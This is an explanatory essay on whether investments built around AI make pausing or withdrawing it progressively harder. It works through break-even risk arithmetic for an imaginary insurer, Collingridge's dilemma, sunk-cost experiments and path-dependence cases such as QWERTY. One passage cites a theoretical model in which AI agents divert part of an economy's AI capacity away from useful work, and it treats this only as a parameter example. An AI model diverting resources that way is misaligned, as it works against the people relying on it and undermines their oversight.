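# Do investments built around AI make pausing its deployment progressively harder?

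## What is the claim, and what would a pause stop?

A pause on AI deployment is a decision by a company or a government to temporarily stop using artificial intelligence (AI) systems or putting them to new uses. People who study AI governance discuss it as a response to evidence of serious harm. One worry is that a pause gets harder as AI spreads, because firms, workers and governments spend money on things that are worth more when AI is in use, such as data centres, software that calls on a model, reorganised offices and new skills. Economists call this complementary investment. The more of it there is, the more a society gives up by switching AI off, so a pause that would have caused small losses in an early year may cause very large ones in a later year.

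Stated precisely, the claim is about a threshold. Suppose the use of AI carries some yearly probability of serious harm. Below a certain level it is better to carry on, and above that level it is better to stop. That level is the break-even risk. The claim is that the break-even risk rises as complementary investments accumulate, so that evidence which would have justified a pause early no longer justifies one later. With made-up numbers: if the break-even risk is 1% a year at first and 5% ten years on, then a finding that the true risk is 3% calls for a pause at the start and not at the end, though the finding is the same. (Why money already spent should move the threshold at all is a matter of arithmetic, and less obvious than it looks.)

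A later pause would still be possible, and refusing one would not necessarily be a mistake. If hospitals and power grids depend on AI by then, stopping would do more damage, and it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence first. But refusing can be reasonable at every later date and still leave everybody worse off than an early stop would have. Lock-in is a state in which leaving a technology costs much more than never having adopted it would have. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists among its causes coordination effects, organisational routines, governance arrangements and accidents of history, as well as sunk costs, which is money already spent that stopping cannot recover.

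### Technologies that others build around

The argument applies most strongly to what economists call a general purpose technology. The standard definition, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, has three parts. The technology is pervasive, meaning that most sectors of the economy can use it. It keeps improving. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Those industries then produce their own inventions, which prompt further improvement in the technology. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, treat this loop as what distinguishes general purpose technologies from other useful technologies, and call the adopters' share of the work co-invention.

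Economists do not all agree that AI is a general purpose technology. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, group it with the steam engine and electricity without reservation. Agrawal and colleagues assumed it was one for their analysis, but allowed that it might be an extension of the computer, or not a general purpose technology at all. The category is also loose. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, complained that other economists' lists ran from the waterwheel to the laser. For the question of pausing, the label matters less than whether users have to rebuild things around AI to get much out of it.

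Electricity is the standard example of such rebuilding, largely because of a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) had already described the engineering. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even when no one was using the machines below, and if a shaft broke, all the machines in the room stopped.

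The first electric motors went into this arrangement without changing it. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Factories later adopted "group drive", with one motor for each cluster of related machines, and then "unit drive", with a motor for each machine. Unit drive let owners remove the shafts and abandon the floor plan that the shafts had required. They could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that material moved through the plant. According to Devine, steam engines provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century, and electric motors provided about 78% in 1929. David and Wright report that in American manufacturing, output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by more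 than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after some three decades of growth below 1%.

The delay came mostly from the old factories. They still worked, and tearing down a serviceable steam plant did not pay. (Rebuilding was not the whole story. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and David and Wright also credit a labour market in which industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to prices within a decade.)

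The change that matters for a pause is that returning to steam became harder. If the Taftville mill had lost its current in 1895, its owners could probably have reconnected the steam engines with belts. A unit-drive factory of 1929 had no shafts to connect them to, and nobody had braced its walls to carry any. The fallback is the older method, equipment or skill that people would return to, and here the rebuilding that produced the gains also eliminated it as a by-product. But the steam plant was itself a complementary investment, made around steam, and it slowed the switch to electricity by decades without preventing it.

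With AI, much of the rebuilding is hard to see from outside. Growiec and Prettner point to rearranged workflows and company structures, and to a possible J-curve, in which productivity stagnates or dips during the transition and rises afterwards. Hospitals had a similar experience with electronic medical records. Agrawal and colleagues recount research finding that the savings took several years to appear, and that hospitals without many health-IT workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption. A firm that has bought AI licences but reorganised nothing is in the same position as the Taftville mill and could stop using AI next week. So the number of AI users is a poor measure of how hard a pause would be.

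### Training, deployment and three kinds of pause

Developers first train a model and then deploy it, meaning they let people use it. A pause can apply to either step. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November 2026 the AI company Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Customers keep their existing tools during such a delay. The chips set aside for the training run sit idle unless the developer uses them to serve customers, and some of the researchers' time goes unused. The pause that Lifland (2026) wants as soon as possible, in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would also apply to research and development.

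Pauses in deployment vary a good deal. Under a freeze, developers stop releasing more capable models, but existing ones stay in use. OpenAI did something close to this in 2019, when it withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for about nine months while letting people use smaller ones. Anything users have already built can keep running under a freeze. The money at risk is what was spent in expectation of better models: on a finished model that cannot be sold, on data centres sized for demand that has yet to appear, or on a start-up whose product will work only with the next release. Developers can still train new models privately during a freeze.

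An expansion limit keeps existing models out of new uses. In November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed one, a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). The ban covers manufacture, distribution and sale, starts 90 days after signing and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). It idles the toymakers' designs, tooling and stock. Some of these toys were already on sale, so the ban is closer to a withdrawal for their makers, while the developers of the underlying models lose one market among many. An expansion limit also slows the growth of the investments that would make a later withdrawal expensive.

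Withdrawal means switching off AI systems that people already use. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. In a general withdrawal, everything users have built around a model goes idle at once, including the software connected to it, the workflows that depend on it and the skills of the staff who supervise it. The data centres that serve the model also go idle unless their owners find other work for them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that a naive shutdown could seriously disrupt users, clients and dependent services.

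Restrictions can be finer than these categories. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes options ranging from blocking particular users, through hourly caps and bans on high-stakes applications, to full shutdown. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company discovers that people are using its model to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country, so it reinstates a cap on hourly requests. It exempts approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. The exemption is sensible, but it means the pause doesn't cover some of the places where a failure of the model would do the most damage. O'Brien and colleagues expect restrictions to be difficult because users come to depend on what a new model can do. Their scheme also assumes that the developer controls access, and they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable where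 anyone can download and run the model.

The claim about rising thresholds therefore applies mainly to withdrawal. It applies to a freeze only to the extent that money has been spent in advance on stronger models, and to a training pause in much the same limited way. Someone who argues that AI is too embedded in the economy to pause, and concludes that nobody should delay the next model, is using the economic cost of withdrawal as an objection to delay.

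### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this worry about technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car (recounted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harms, but too much else depended on the car to change it easily. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that technologies come to depend on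 one another, so changing one means changing many.

The claim about AI uses a quantity, the break-even risk, to express the second half of the dilemma. It also depends on the first half. If people could establish the harms of AI early, a rising break-even risk would do little damage, because they could decide whether to pause before it rose.

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was that, since prediction would fail, people should prefer decisions they can correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. When nobody can tell in advance what a correction would cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones. His warning signs were long lead times, large unit size, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he applied them to nuclear power and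 the American space shuttle, among other cases. In AI, a large data centre shows most of these signs, while a monthly subscription to a model shows hardly any on the customer's side.

Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and that nobody can know how much at the stage when Collingridge wants people to pay for it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial, in which case the money would be wasted. This is a strong argument against keeping everything reversible as a general rule, but a weaker one against modest precautions such as keeping a manual procedure in working order, which a hospital or a bank can price today. Croy himself concludes, more moderately, that foresight comes in degrees and that developers should include some correctable options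 among those they pursue.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, doubt that any of Collingridge's assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to steer technology still hold as he stated them. They also note that he is vague about what "early" and "late" mean. This is a problem for AI because a bank may have relied on a fraud-detection model for years and be trying out its first AI agents this month, so there is no single date at which AI as a whole passes from easy to hard to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions and is not a universal constant. If so, how fast the threshold rises is partly a matter of choice.

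### What would count for and against the claim

Heavy spending on AI is weak evidence by itself that pausing has become harder, since the money may have gone into things that wear out quickly or have other uses. The absence of a pause is also weak evidence, because a government that thinks the risk is low would not pause even if pausing were easy.

Better support would come from cases in which the same task became harder to do without AI over time. For example, a hospital might be able to return to its manual procedure after one year of using AI but not after five, because the staff who knew the procedure had left. Another supporting case would be regulators who acted against a little-used technology on thin evidence but demanded much stronger evidence before acting against an equally dangerous one in wide use. However, AI also improves every year, and a better product is harder to give up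 even for someone who has built nothing around it. To separate this explanation from the effect of investment, researchers could compare users of the same model and see whether those who reorganised their work around it lose more when it is taken away.

The claim would look weaker if owners had to replace most of the equipment every few years, since they could stop at each replacement with little loss. It would also look weaker if past societies had given up deeply embedded technologies without losing much, or if AI systems had been withdrawn with little trouble because the fallback still worked. Even if the claim is true, it could matter less than it seems to, because evidence of danger may grow faster than the amount of evidence needed to justify a pause. Pausing would then become easier to justify each year, even as the losses it would cause grew.

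## How can money already spent make stopping more costly?

Past spending on AI can make a pause more costly because the assets it paid for lose value when the AI is switched off. For example, a company that has rebuilt its offices around AI would find those offices much less valuable without it. This reasoning is consistent with the economic principle of ignoring sunk costs. The money already spent is gone whether or not the company pauses, so it should have no bearing on the decision, but the fall in the offices' value is a result of pausing and should count.

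### When two investments are complements

Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give a definition that is easy to apply here. Activities are complements if doing more of some of them increases the return to doing more of the others. Write f(a, K) for the yearly value of what an organisation produces, where a is 1 if it uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, and K is its stock of equipment, software and training. AI and K are complements if, whenever K₂ is larger than K₁,

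f(1, K₂) − f(0, K₂) > f(1, K₁) − f(0, K₁).

The left side is the gain from using AI with a lot of this capital, and the right side is the gain with a little. Rearranging the terms gives f(1, K₂) − f(1, K₁) > f(0, K₂) − f(0, K₁), so the capital is also worth more when AI is on. Milgrom and Roberts also allow the two sides to be equal. If both activities can vary smoothly, the condition is that the cross-partial derivative of f is positive, but the inequality is more useful here because switching a system off is usually a yes-or-no choice.

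An imaginary insurer uses AI to process claims. If it only buys licences, AI is worth $30,000 a year more than the old method, in which clerks read every claim. If it also spends $600,000 on a new claims database, software and retraining, that advantage rises to $100,000 a year. The $600,000 investment costs $60,000 a year in interest and wear, so the insurer makes it because the remaining $40,000 is more than the $30,000 it would gain from licences alone.

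Milgrom and Roberts argued that companies outside Japan often failed when they copied single features of Japanese management because a half-changed organisation can do worse than either the old system or the new one. Removing a single part of a new system can cause the same problem. An insurer that switches AI off still has forms designed for software and too few clerks to read them, so it may process claims more slowly than it did before it adopted AI.

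### The break-even risk, before and after

Suppose that each year AI has some chance of causing a disaster that costs 1,000, such as a fault that makes it refuse thousands of valid claims before anyone notices. Assume that stopping removes this risk completely, and that the insurer treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 the same as a certain loss of 10. The insurer should then use AI as long as the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly harm.

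Before it invests, the insurer compares the harm with a net gain of 100 − 60 = 40, so the break-even risk is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4% a year. After it invests, it owes the interest and the database goes out of date whether AI is on or off. Stopping would then lose the full 100 and save none of the 60, so the break-even risk rises to 10% a year.

Nothing about AI or the danger has changed between these two calculations. The threshold for stopping rises from 4% to 10% because the insurer follows the rule to ignore sunk costs. If it kept counting the 60 a year as a cost of AI, as though stopping would save that money, it would still stop at 4%.

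Suppose the true risk turns out to be 7%. The insurer would not have invested had it known this, because the expected harm of 70 exceeds the net gain of 40. Once it has invested, it is right to continue, because the expected harm of 70 is less than the gain of 100 from continuing. Continuing leaves it 30 a year worse off than if it had never adopted AI (100 − 60 − 70), but stopping would leave it 60 a year worse off.

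The fallback can then get worse. After a few years, the clerks who knew the old method have left, and going back to it would yield 20 a year less than before. Stopping would now lose the insurer 120 a year, and the break-even risk is 12%. Later, half of the capital is due for replacement. The insurer has to commit 30 a year again to continue and would save that money by stopping, so the loss from stopping falls to 90 a year and the break-even risk to 9%.

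In general, the break-even risk equals the yearly gain from AI, plus any decay of the fallback, minus the yearly costs that stopping would still avoid, all divided by the cost of the disaster.

| Insurer's situation | Yearly loss from stopping | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Licences only, nothing rebuilt | 30 | 3% |
| About to invest 600 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 4% |
| 600 invested | 100 | 10% |
| Fallback has decayed by 20 a year | 100 + 20 = 120 | 12% |
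| Half the capital due for replacement | 120 − 30 = 90 | 9% |
| All the capital due for replacement | 120 − 60 = 60 | 6% |

The cost of the disaster has to include harm to other people. If policyholders bear half of it and the insurer counts only its own half, it will carry on until the risk reaches 20%.

### Three channels

The jump from 4% to 10% comes from costs that the insurer can no longer avoid, but unavoidable costs alone don't change the break-even risk. If the insurer had spent the 600 on a new roof, it couldn't recover that money either, but the roof would be equally useful with or without AI, so the break-even risk would stay at 3%.

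Complementarity raises the gross return to 100 a year, from the 30 that licences alone would have given. By itself, it also has little effect on the threshold. Suppose the insurer had rented the database and the software for the same 60 a year, on contracts it could cancel at any time. AI would still return 100 a year, but stopping would save the 60, so the threshold would stay at 4%. The effect is large only if the insurer can't recover its spending and what it bought is useful mainly alongside AI.

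The ability to work without AI can decay even without investment. Clerks at an insurer that has bought only AI licences can still lose their skills, and the insurer can drop AI easily only while they remember how to read a claim. Replacing worn-out capital doesn't restore those skills, which is why the last row of the table shows 6% rather than 4%.

Lost skills may also be hard to recover. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model of people who delegate tasks to AI and finds that skills return far more slowly than they fade. In the model, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than the baseline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Past spending can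 also strain the insurer's budget. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) includes financial constraints among the reasons why people may rationally let past spending influence them. If the insurer has put its savings into AI, it may be unable to pay for retraining its clerks even when retraining would be worthwhile.

### The price of a freeze or a short withdrawal

These figures are for switching AI off permanently. A freeze costs much less. Suppose the next generation of models would raise the insurer's yearly gain from 100 to 115. A freeze gives up the extra 15 but keeps the 100, so it is worthwhile if the new models would add more than 1.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. The 600 already invested doesn't change that threshold.

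Money spent in anticipation of new models makes stopping more costly through the same mechanism, on a smaller scale. If the insurer spends 100 preparing for them, at a cost of 10 a year, its break-even figure rises from 0.5 points before the spending to 1.5 points afterwards.

A freeze also removes less danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the hazard of having a model in the world, which accumulates for as long as people use it, from the hazard of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A freeze on development stops the second hazard while it lasts, but the first continues. If the insurer's current model is the dangerous one, a freeze costs little but leaves most of that danger in place.

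The 15 a year may be partly recoverable, too. In Gan's model, the computing power available to an AI developer doubles every six months. A developer that starts a year late can therefore follow its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for customers or safety research. But if risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of development, catching up quickly could add more risk than the pause removed.

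Gan also estimates what customers lose, though for a harsher policy than a freeze. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, which leaves customers with nothing for a while, and then carries out the postponed development. In the version with the smallest losses, the research phase lasts 7.5 months, and customers lose about 4% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, but 52% of the value over the first two. In a more cautious version, they lose 13% over five years and everything in the first two. The five-year percentages are small because services grow so quickly in the model that five years of them are worth almost fourteen times as much as the first two. The parameters come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not from data. The customers in the model have also built nothing around AI, so the estimates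 leave out idle databases and clerks who have to relearn their jobs. Losses would be higher in an economy full of insurers like the one above.

A temporary withdrawal costs the returns for as long as it lasts, plus whatever decays in the meantime. Suppose the insurer, with its weakened fallback, switches AI off for three months. It loses 30, a quarter of the yearly return of 120, and then spends 10 on refreshing the software and retraining staff. If the yearly risk is 8%, the withdrawal avoids an expected harm of 20, which doesn't justify it on its own. But if engineers use the three months to find the fault and halve the risk, the insurer avoids another 40 of expected harm every year afterwards and makes up the remaining 20 within six months of restarting. A yearly risk of 8% can therefore justify a three-month withdrawal, even though it is below the 12% needed to justify stopping for good.

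These sums probably understate the cost of the first few weeks. The figure of 20 for the decayed fallback is based on the old method running again, though less well than before, and right after a sudden switch-off it may not be running at all.

### Entry and exit under uncertainty

So far we have assumed that the insurer knows the risk. If it doesn't, there is another reason for the threshold to be higher after investing than before.

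*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) works out when a firm should enter and leave a market if the price of its product changes unpredictably. For example, a firm might make one unit a year at a running cost of $1, after paying $4 to enter, none of which it gets back when it leaves. At an interest rate of 2.5%, the interest on the entry cost is 10 cents a year. If the price were certain never to change, the firm would enter at any price above $1.10 and leave at any price below $1. If the price instead drifts up or down by around 10% in a typical year, Dixit's equations give an entry price of $1.47 and an exit price of 77 cents.

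The firm waits for $1.47 because the price might fall just after it has paid its $4. It stays in at 80 cents, losing 20 cents a year, because leaving would destroy the investment, and it would have to pay the $4 again if the price recovered. Between 77 cents and $1.47, whether the firm is in the market depends on past prices, an effect economists call hysteresis. A small sunk cost is enough to produce it. With an entry cost of 50 cents, the firm still waits for about $1.18 and stays until about 86 cents. Real firms behave roughly like this. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) starts from the observation that companies stay in business through long periods of operating losses.

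The insurer's uncertainty is about the risk. By the same reasoning, it should wait to invest until its estimate of the risk is somewhat below 4%. Once it has invested, it should continue even if the estimate rises somewhat above 10%, because the next estimate may be lower and the database would be expensive to rebuild.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI. In Dixit's model, leaving destroys the investment. An insurer that can switch AI off for a year and still have its database afterward gives up much less by stopping, so it has less reason to keep using AI. Dixit's firm can also keep making small losses and leave whenever it likes, but after a disaster the insurer, or anyone else, may have no later chance to stop. That is a reason to stop early. Whether it outweighs the reason to continue depends on how quickly people learn about the risk.

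*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this reasoning to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. The paper presents a model, not a study of what companies do, and Tewari works at a venture capital firm. In the model, a company can deploy AI now at a sunk cost, run a small pilot, or wait. If models are improving fast and a system installed today would gain little from the improvement, it can be best to run a pilot and postpone the full investment. A company that does this also has less to lose from a pause. But if the system is modular, so that newer models fit into it without much rebuilding, full deployment now can be the better choice. Modular design therefore affects a pause in two ways, by making it easier to replace one model with another and by encouraging companies to commit to AI sooner.

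### The sunk cost fallacy

People also continue with things just because they have already paid for them. This is the sunk cost fallacy, and the best-known evidence for it comes from a university theatre. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. They excluded six buyers who had come as couples, then counted ticket stubs. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

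In one questionnaire, students imagined running an airline company and deciding whether to spend $1 million on developing a plane invisible to radar, after a competitor had brought out a better one. When the project was already 90% complete and the money would finish it, 41 of 48 students said they would spend it. When nothing had been spent yet, only 10 of 60 said they would. In a similar exercise about ski trips, having taken an economics course made no difference to students' answers.

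Later experiments with real choices have found much smaller effects. In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) object that buyers in the theatre study may have taken a higher price as a sign of better plays. Each group in that study also had fewer than twenty people. In the paper's first experiment, 1,806 people paid to enter an online counting game after being told how the price would vary, so that it carried no information about quality. Paying $2 more led people to play 1.1 minutes longer, in a task that averaged about 14 minutes. This effect was 0.09 of a standard deviation and barely distinguishable from chance. A second experiment varied how long people had to watch an advertisement before a YouTube video, across 11,328 videos. Longer advertisements did not make people watch more of the video overall, and more people left before it started.

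Ketel, Linde and colleagues (2016), in *Tuition fees and sunk-cost effects*, gave students random discounts on extra tutorials and found no effect on attendance in the full sample. The results were consistent with an effect among students whose survey answers suggested they were prone to the sunk-cost fallacy. There is somewhat more support for the motive Arkes and Blumer proposed, a wish not to look wasteful. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, repeated three older studies of this motive, and two replicated.

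The sunk-cost fallacy is probably real, but small and inconsistent when people are spending their own money or time. None of these experiments involved a government or a board of directors with billions at stake, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect would be in those settings, and it would be unwise to rest the case for lock-in on it.

The argument doesn't depend on the sunk-cost fallacy. The theatregoers all held the same season ticket and differed only in what they had paid, whereas the insurer's reason to continue is what it owns. If it had received the database, the software and the training for free, its break-even risk would still be 10%. If it had paid the 600 and received software that didn't work, it would have nothing to protect, and only the fallacy would keep it going.

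In practice, the sunk cost fallacy is easy to confuse with a sound reason to finish a project. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get as many plants as possible under construction before opponents noticed, because by then "no one in their right mind will stop us". They call this reasoning irrational, which it is if the point of finishing is to avoid wasting money already spent. But a nearly finished plant costs little to complete and may produce electricity for decades. A rational government could therefore decide to complete a plant it would never have agreed to start, so the executive's plan would work whether or not the government committed the fallacy.

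### Where the argument fails

Stopping costs less if the capital has other uses. If the insurer could sell part of what it bought for 400, stopping would save 40 a year in interest and wear, and the break-even risk would be 6% instead of 10%. If it could resell everything at full price, the break-even risk would return to 4%. The insurer is likely to recover more of its spending on general-purpose computers and buildings than on retraining or reorganising an office. However, resale prices are a poor guide if every insurer has to give up AI in the same month. A single insurer that gives up AI can sell its equipment to another, but when all of them stop, the equipment is worth only what someone will pay for it outside AI.

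**A close substitute exists.** If the insurer can replace its model with conventional software that does 85% as well with the same database, stopping loses 15 a year and the break-even risk is 1.5%. The investment doesn't raise this threshold, which was also 1.5% beforehand, because the database would be useful with either system. The substitute helps only if it doesn't carry the same danger. A rival company's model might be enough when the fault is particular to one model, but not when the danger is common to all such models or the government has withdrawn them all.

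**The capital wears out quickly.** If the insurer had to replace everything every year, the threshold would be about 6% at every renewal, and only the decay of the fallback would keep it above 4%. Most organisations replace things in stages, though, so everything is never due at once. Given notice, they can stop replacing things. A withdrawal announced one full replacement cycle ahead lets the insurer run its capital down, and costs it much less than one that takes effect immediately.

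**Harm grows with use faster than benefits do.** The break-even risk is the loss from stopping divided by the cost of a disaster, and so far only the loss has changed. In the example it tripled, from 40 to 120. If the cost of a disaster more than triples over the same period, from 1,000 to over 3,000, the break-even risk falls below the original 4%. This could easily happen. If one insurer uses a faulty model, its customers can go elsewhere, but if every insurer relies on that model, they all refuse the same valid claims in the same week, and none of them has clerks to spare.

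The probability of a disaster can also grow with use, which brings the actual risk closer to the threshold without changing the threshold itself. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which AI agents divert some of an economy's AI capacity away from useful work. When a loss reduces that capacity by 20%, useful AI services become scarcer, the agents have more incentive to do productive work, and the probability of a further loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%. That is a 39% drop, about twice the percentage drop in capacity.

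With a ratio like that, cutting back can make sense even when stopping doesn't. Suppose the insurer's yearly risk is 8%, so the expected harm is 80. Stopping would lose 120, more than the harm it would prevent. Cutting AI use by a fifth would lose about 24, if the gains fall in proportion, and would reduce the expected harm by about 31. The cut is worthwhile here once the risk exceeds roughly 6%, half the level that would justify stopping. However, the ratio comes from a single model, which assumes that all AI capacity wears out every period, so nobody in it is ever stuck with old investments.

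## Does history show that societies get stuck with a technology?

People have often kept a technology after something better became available. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. In most of the cases economists have studied, people were stuck with one version of a technology, such as a particular keyboard layout or railway track width, and could have switched to another version that did the same job. A general withdrawal of AI would be different because people would have to do without every version at once. The closest large historical case is fossil fuels.

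### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur set out the standard model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which became a much-cited article in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Firms choose between them one after another, each when its old equipment wears out, and then keep what they chose. Half the firms (type R) naturally prefer A and half (type S) prefer B, and nobody can predict which type will choose next. Each technology improves as more firms adopt it, for instance because manufacturers learn from experience. Arthur calls this increasing returns.

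In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example with payoffs adapted from Arthur's article. A technology's payoff depends on how many firms have already adopted it.

| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type R firm choosing A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Type R firm choosing B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Type S firm choosing A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
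| Type S firm choosing B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. A type S firm's preference for B is worth 2, so it will choose A anyway once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead. From then on both types choose A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats technology A's lead over its rival as a random walk between two barriers. Each adoption raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability until it reaches a barrier, after which everyone adopts the leading technology. With the payoffs above, the barriers are at a lead of 21 for either technology, and reaching one takes 441 adoptions on average. The technologies start out even, but a lead of 10, which could easily arise by chance, gives A a 74% probability of taking the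 whole market.

A shorter example works if each adoption adds a full point, because a lead of three is then decisive. Suppose eight firms arrive in the order R, S, R, R, R, S, S, S. The first five follow their own preferences, which puts A ahead by four to one. The sixth firm is type S, but it would get 8 + 4 = 12 from A and only 10 + 1 = 11 from B, so it chooses A. The last two do the same, and A ends up with seven of the eight. If the same firms arrive in the opposite order, the first three choose B. The fourth is type R and would get 10 from A but 8 + 3 = 11 from B, so it chooses B, and so does everyone after it. B gets all eight, although only the order of arrival has changed.

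The model also has something like a rising threshold for the subsidy needed to change a firm's choice. At the end of the first run, the next type S firm would get 15 from A and 11 from B, so a government would have to pay it more than 4 to choose B. After one more adoption, the government would have to pay more than 5. Arthur concluded that small taxes or subsidies have no effect on a market once it has locked in.

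Neither technology is better overall in this version, so nothing is lost when one wins. In Arthur's second payoff table, there can be a loss. Every firm faces the same payoffs. The payoff from A starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while the payoff from B starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first firm chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody tries B. If 100 firms adopt in groups of ten, they get a total of 1,450 from A, but they would have got 1,750 from B.

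These results depend on the returns continuing to grow. Arthur notes that if A and B both stop improving after a while, they can share the market. He also assumes that a firm's old equipment has worn out and that it must choose either A or B. It cannot wait or go without.

### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to a typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes started developing in the 1860s. Neighbouring metal typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, and the typist could not see the result because the printing point was under the carriage. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and Remington began producing the machine in 1873.

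QWERTY had no great lead at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs avoided jamming, and some had an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. But when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on QWERTY from the start. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had it. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

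David gives three reasons for the lock-in: keyboards and typists' skills had to match, the whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it, and typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Typists' skill was a complementary investment that outlasted the machinery. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

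In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a keyboard layout that he said was easier to learn and allowed faster typing. David cited wartime experiments by the US Navy in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. If that were right, offices had been wasting money for decades. David concluded that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system".

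*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes a Navy report that compared QWERTY with Dvorak's keyboard. No major library had a copy, and they eventually found one at an organisation that promoted Dvorak's keyboard. Fourteen Navy typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen others who received further training on QWERTY gained 28%.

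The Navy's comparison of Dvorak and QWERTY typists was unfair. For the Dvorak group, the report compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, and averaging the first four was enough to cut that group's measured gain by almost half. Nobody recorded how the Navy chose the QWERTY typists. Lieutenant-Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, ran the experiment, according to a later researcher whom Liebowitz and Margolis quote. In 1956 a more careful study by the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, found QWERTY typists about as fast as Dvorak typists or faster, according to an article on the Independent Institute's website.

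Dvorak's layout may still be slightly better. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found a 4% advantage for Dvorak's. Other estimates that Puffert collects range from 2% to about 10%. At 4%, it would take more than 2,000 hours of typing to recover the 83 hours of retraining in the Navy experiment, far longer than ten days.

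Puffert concludes that each side was partly right. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that switching would probably cost more than it gained. They did not refute David's account of how QWERTY won, because they had no evidence that makers of rival typewriters taught their customers to type. So QWERTY is probably the standard because of its history, and the world loses little by keeping it.

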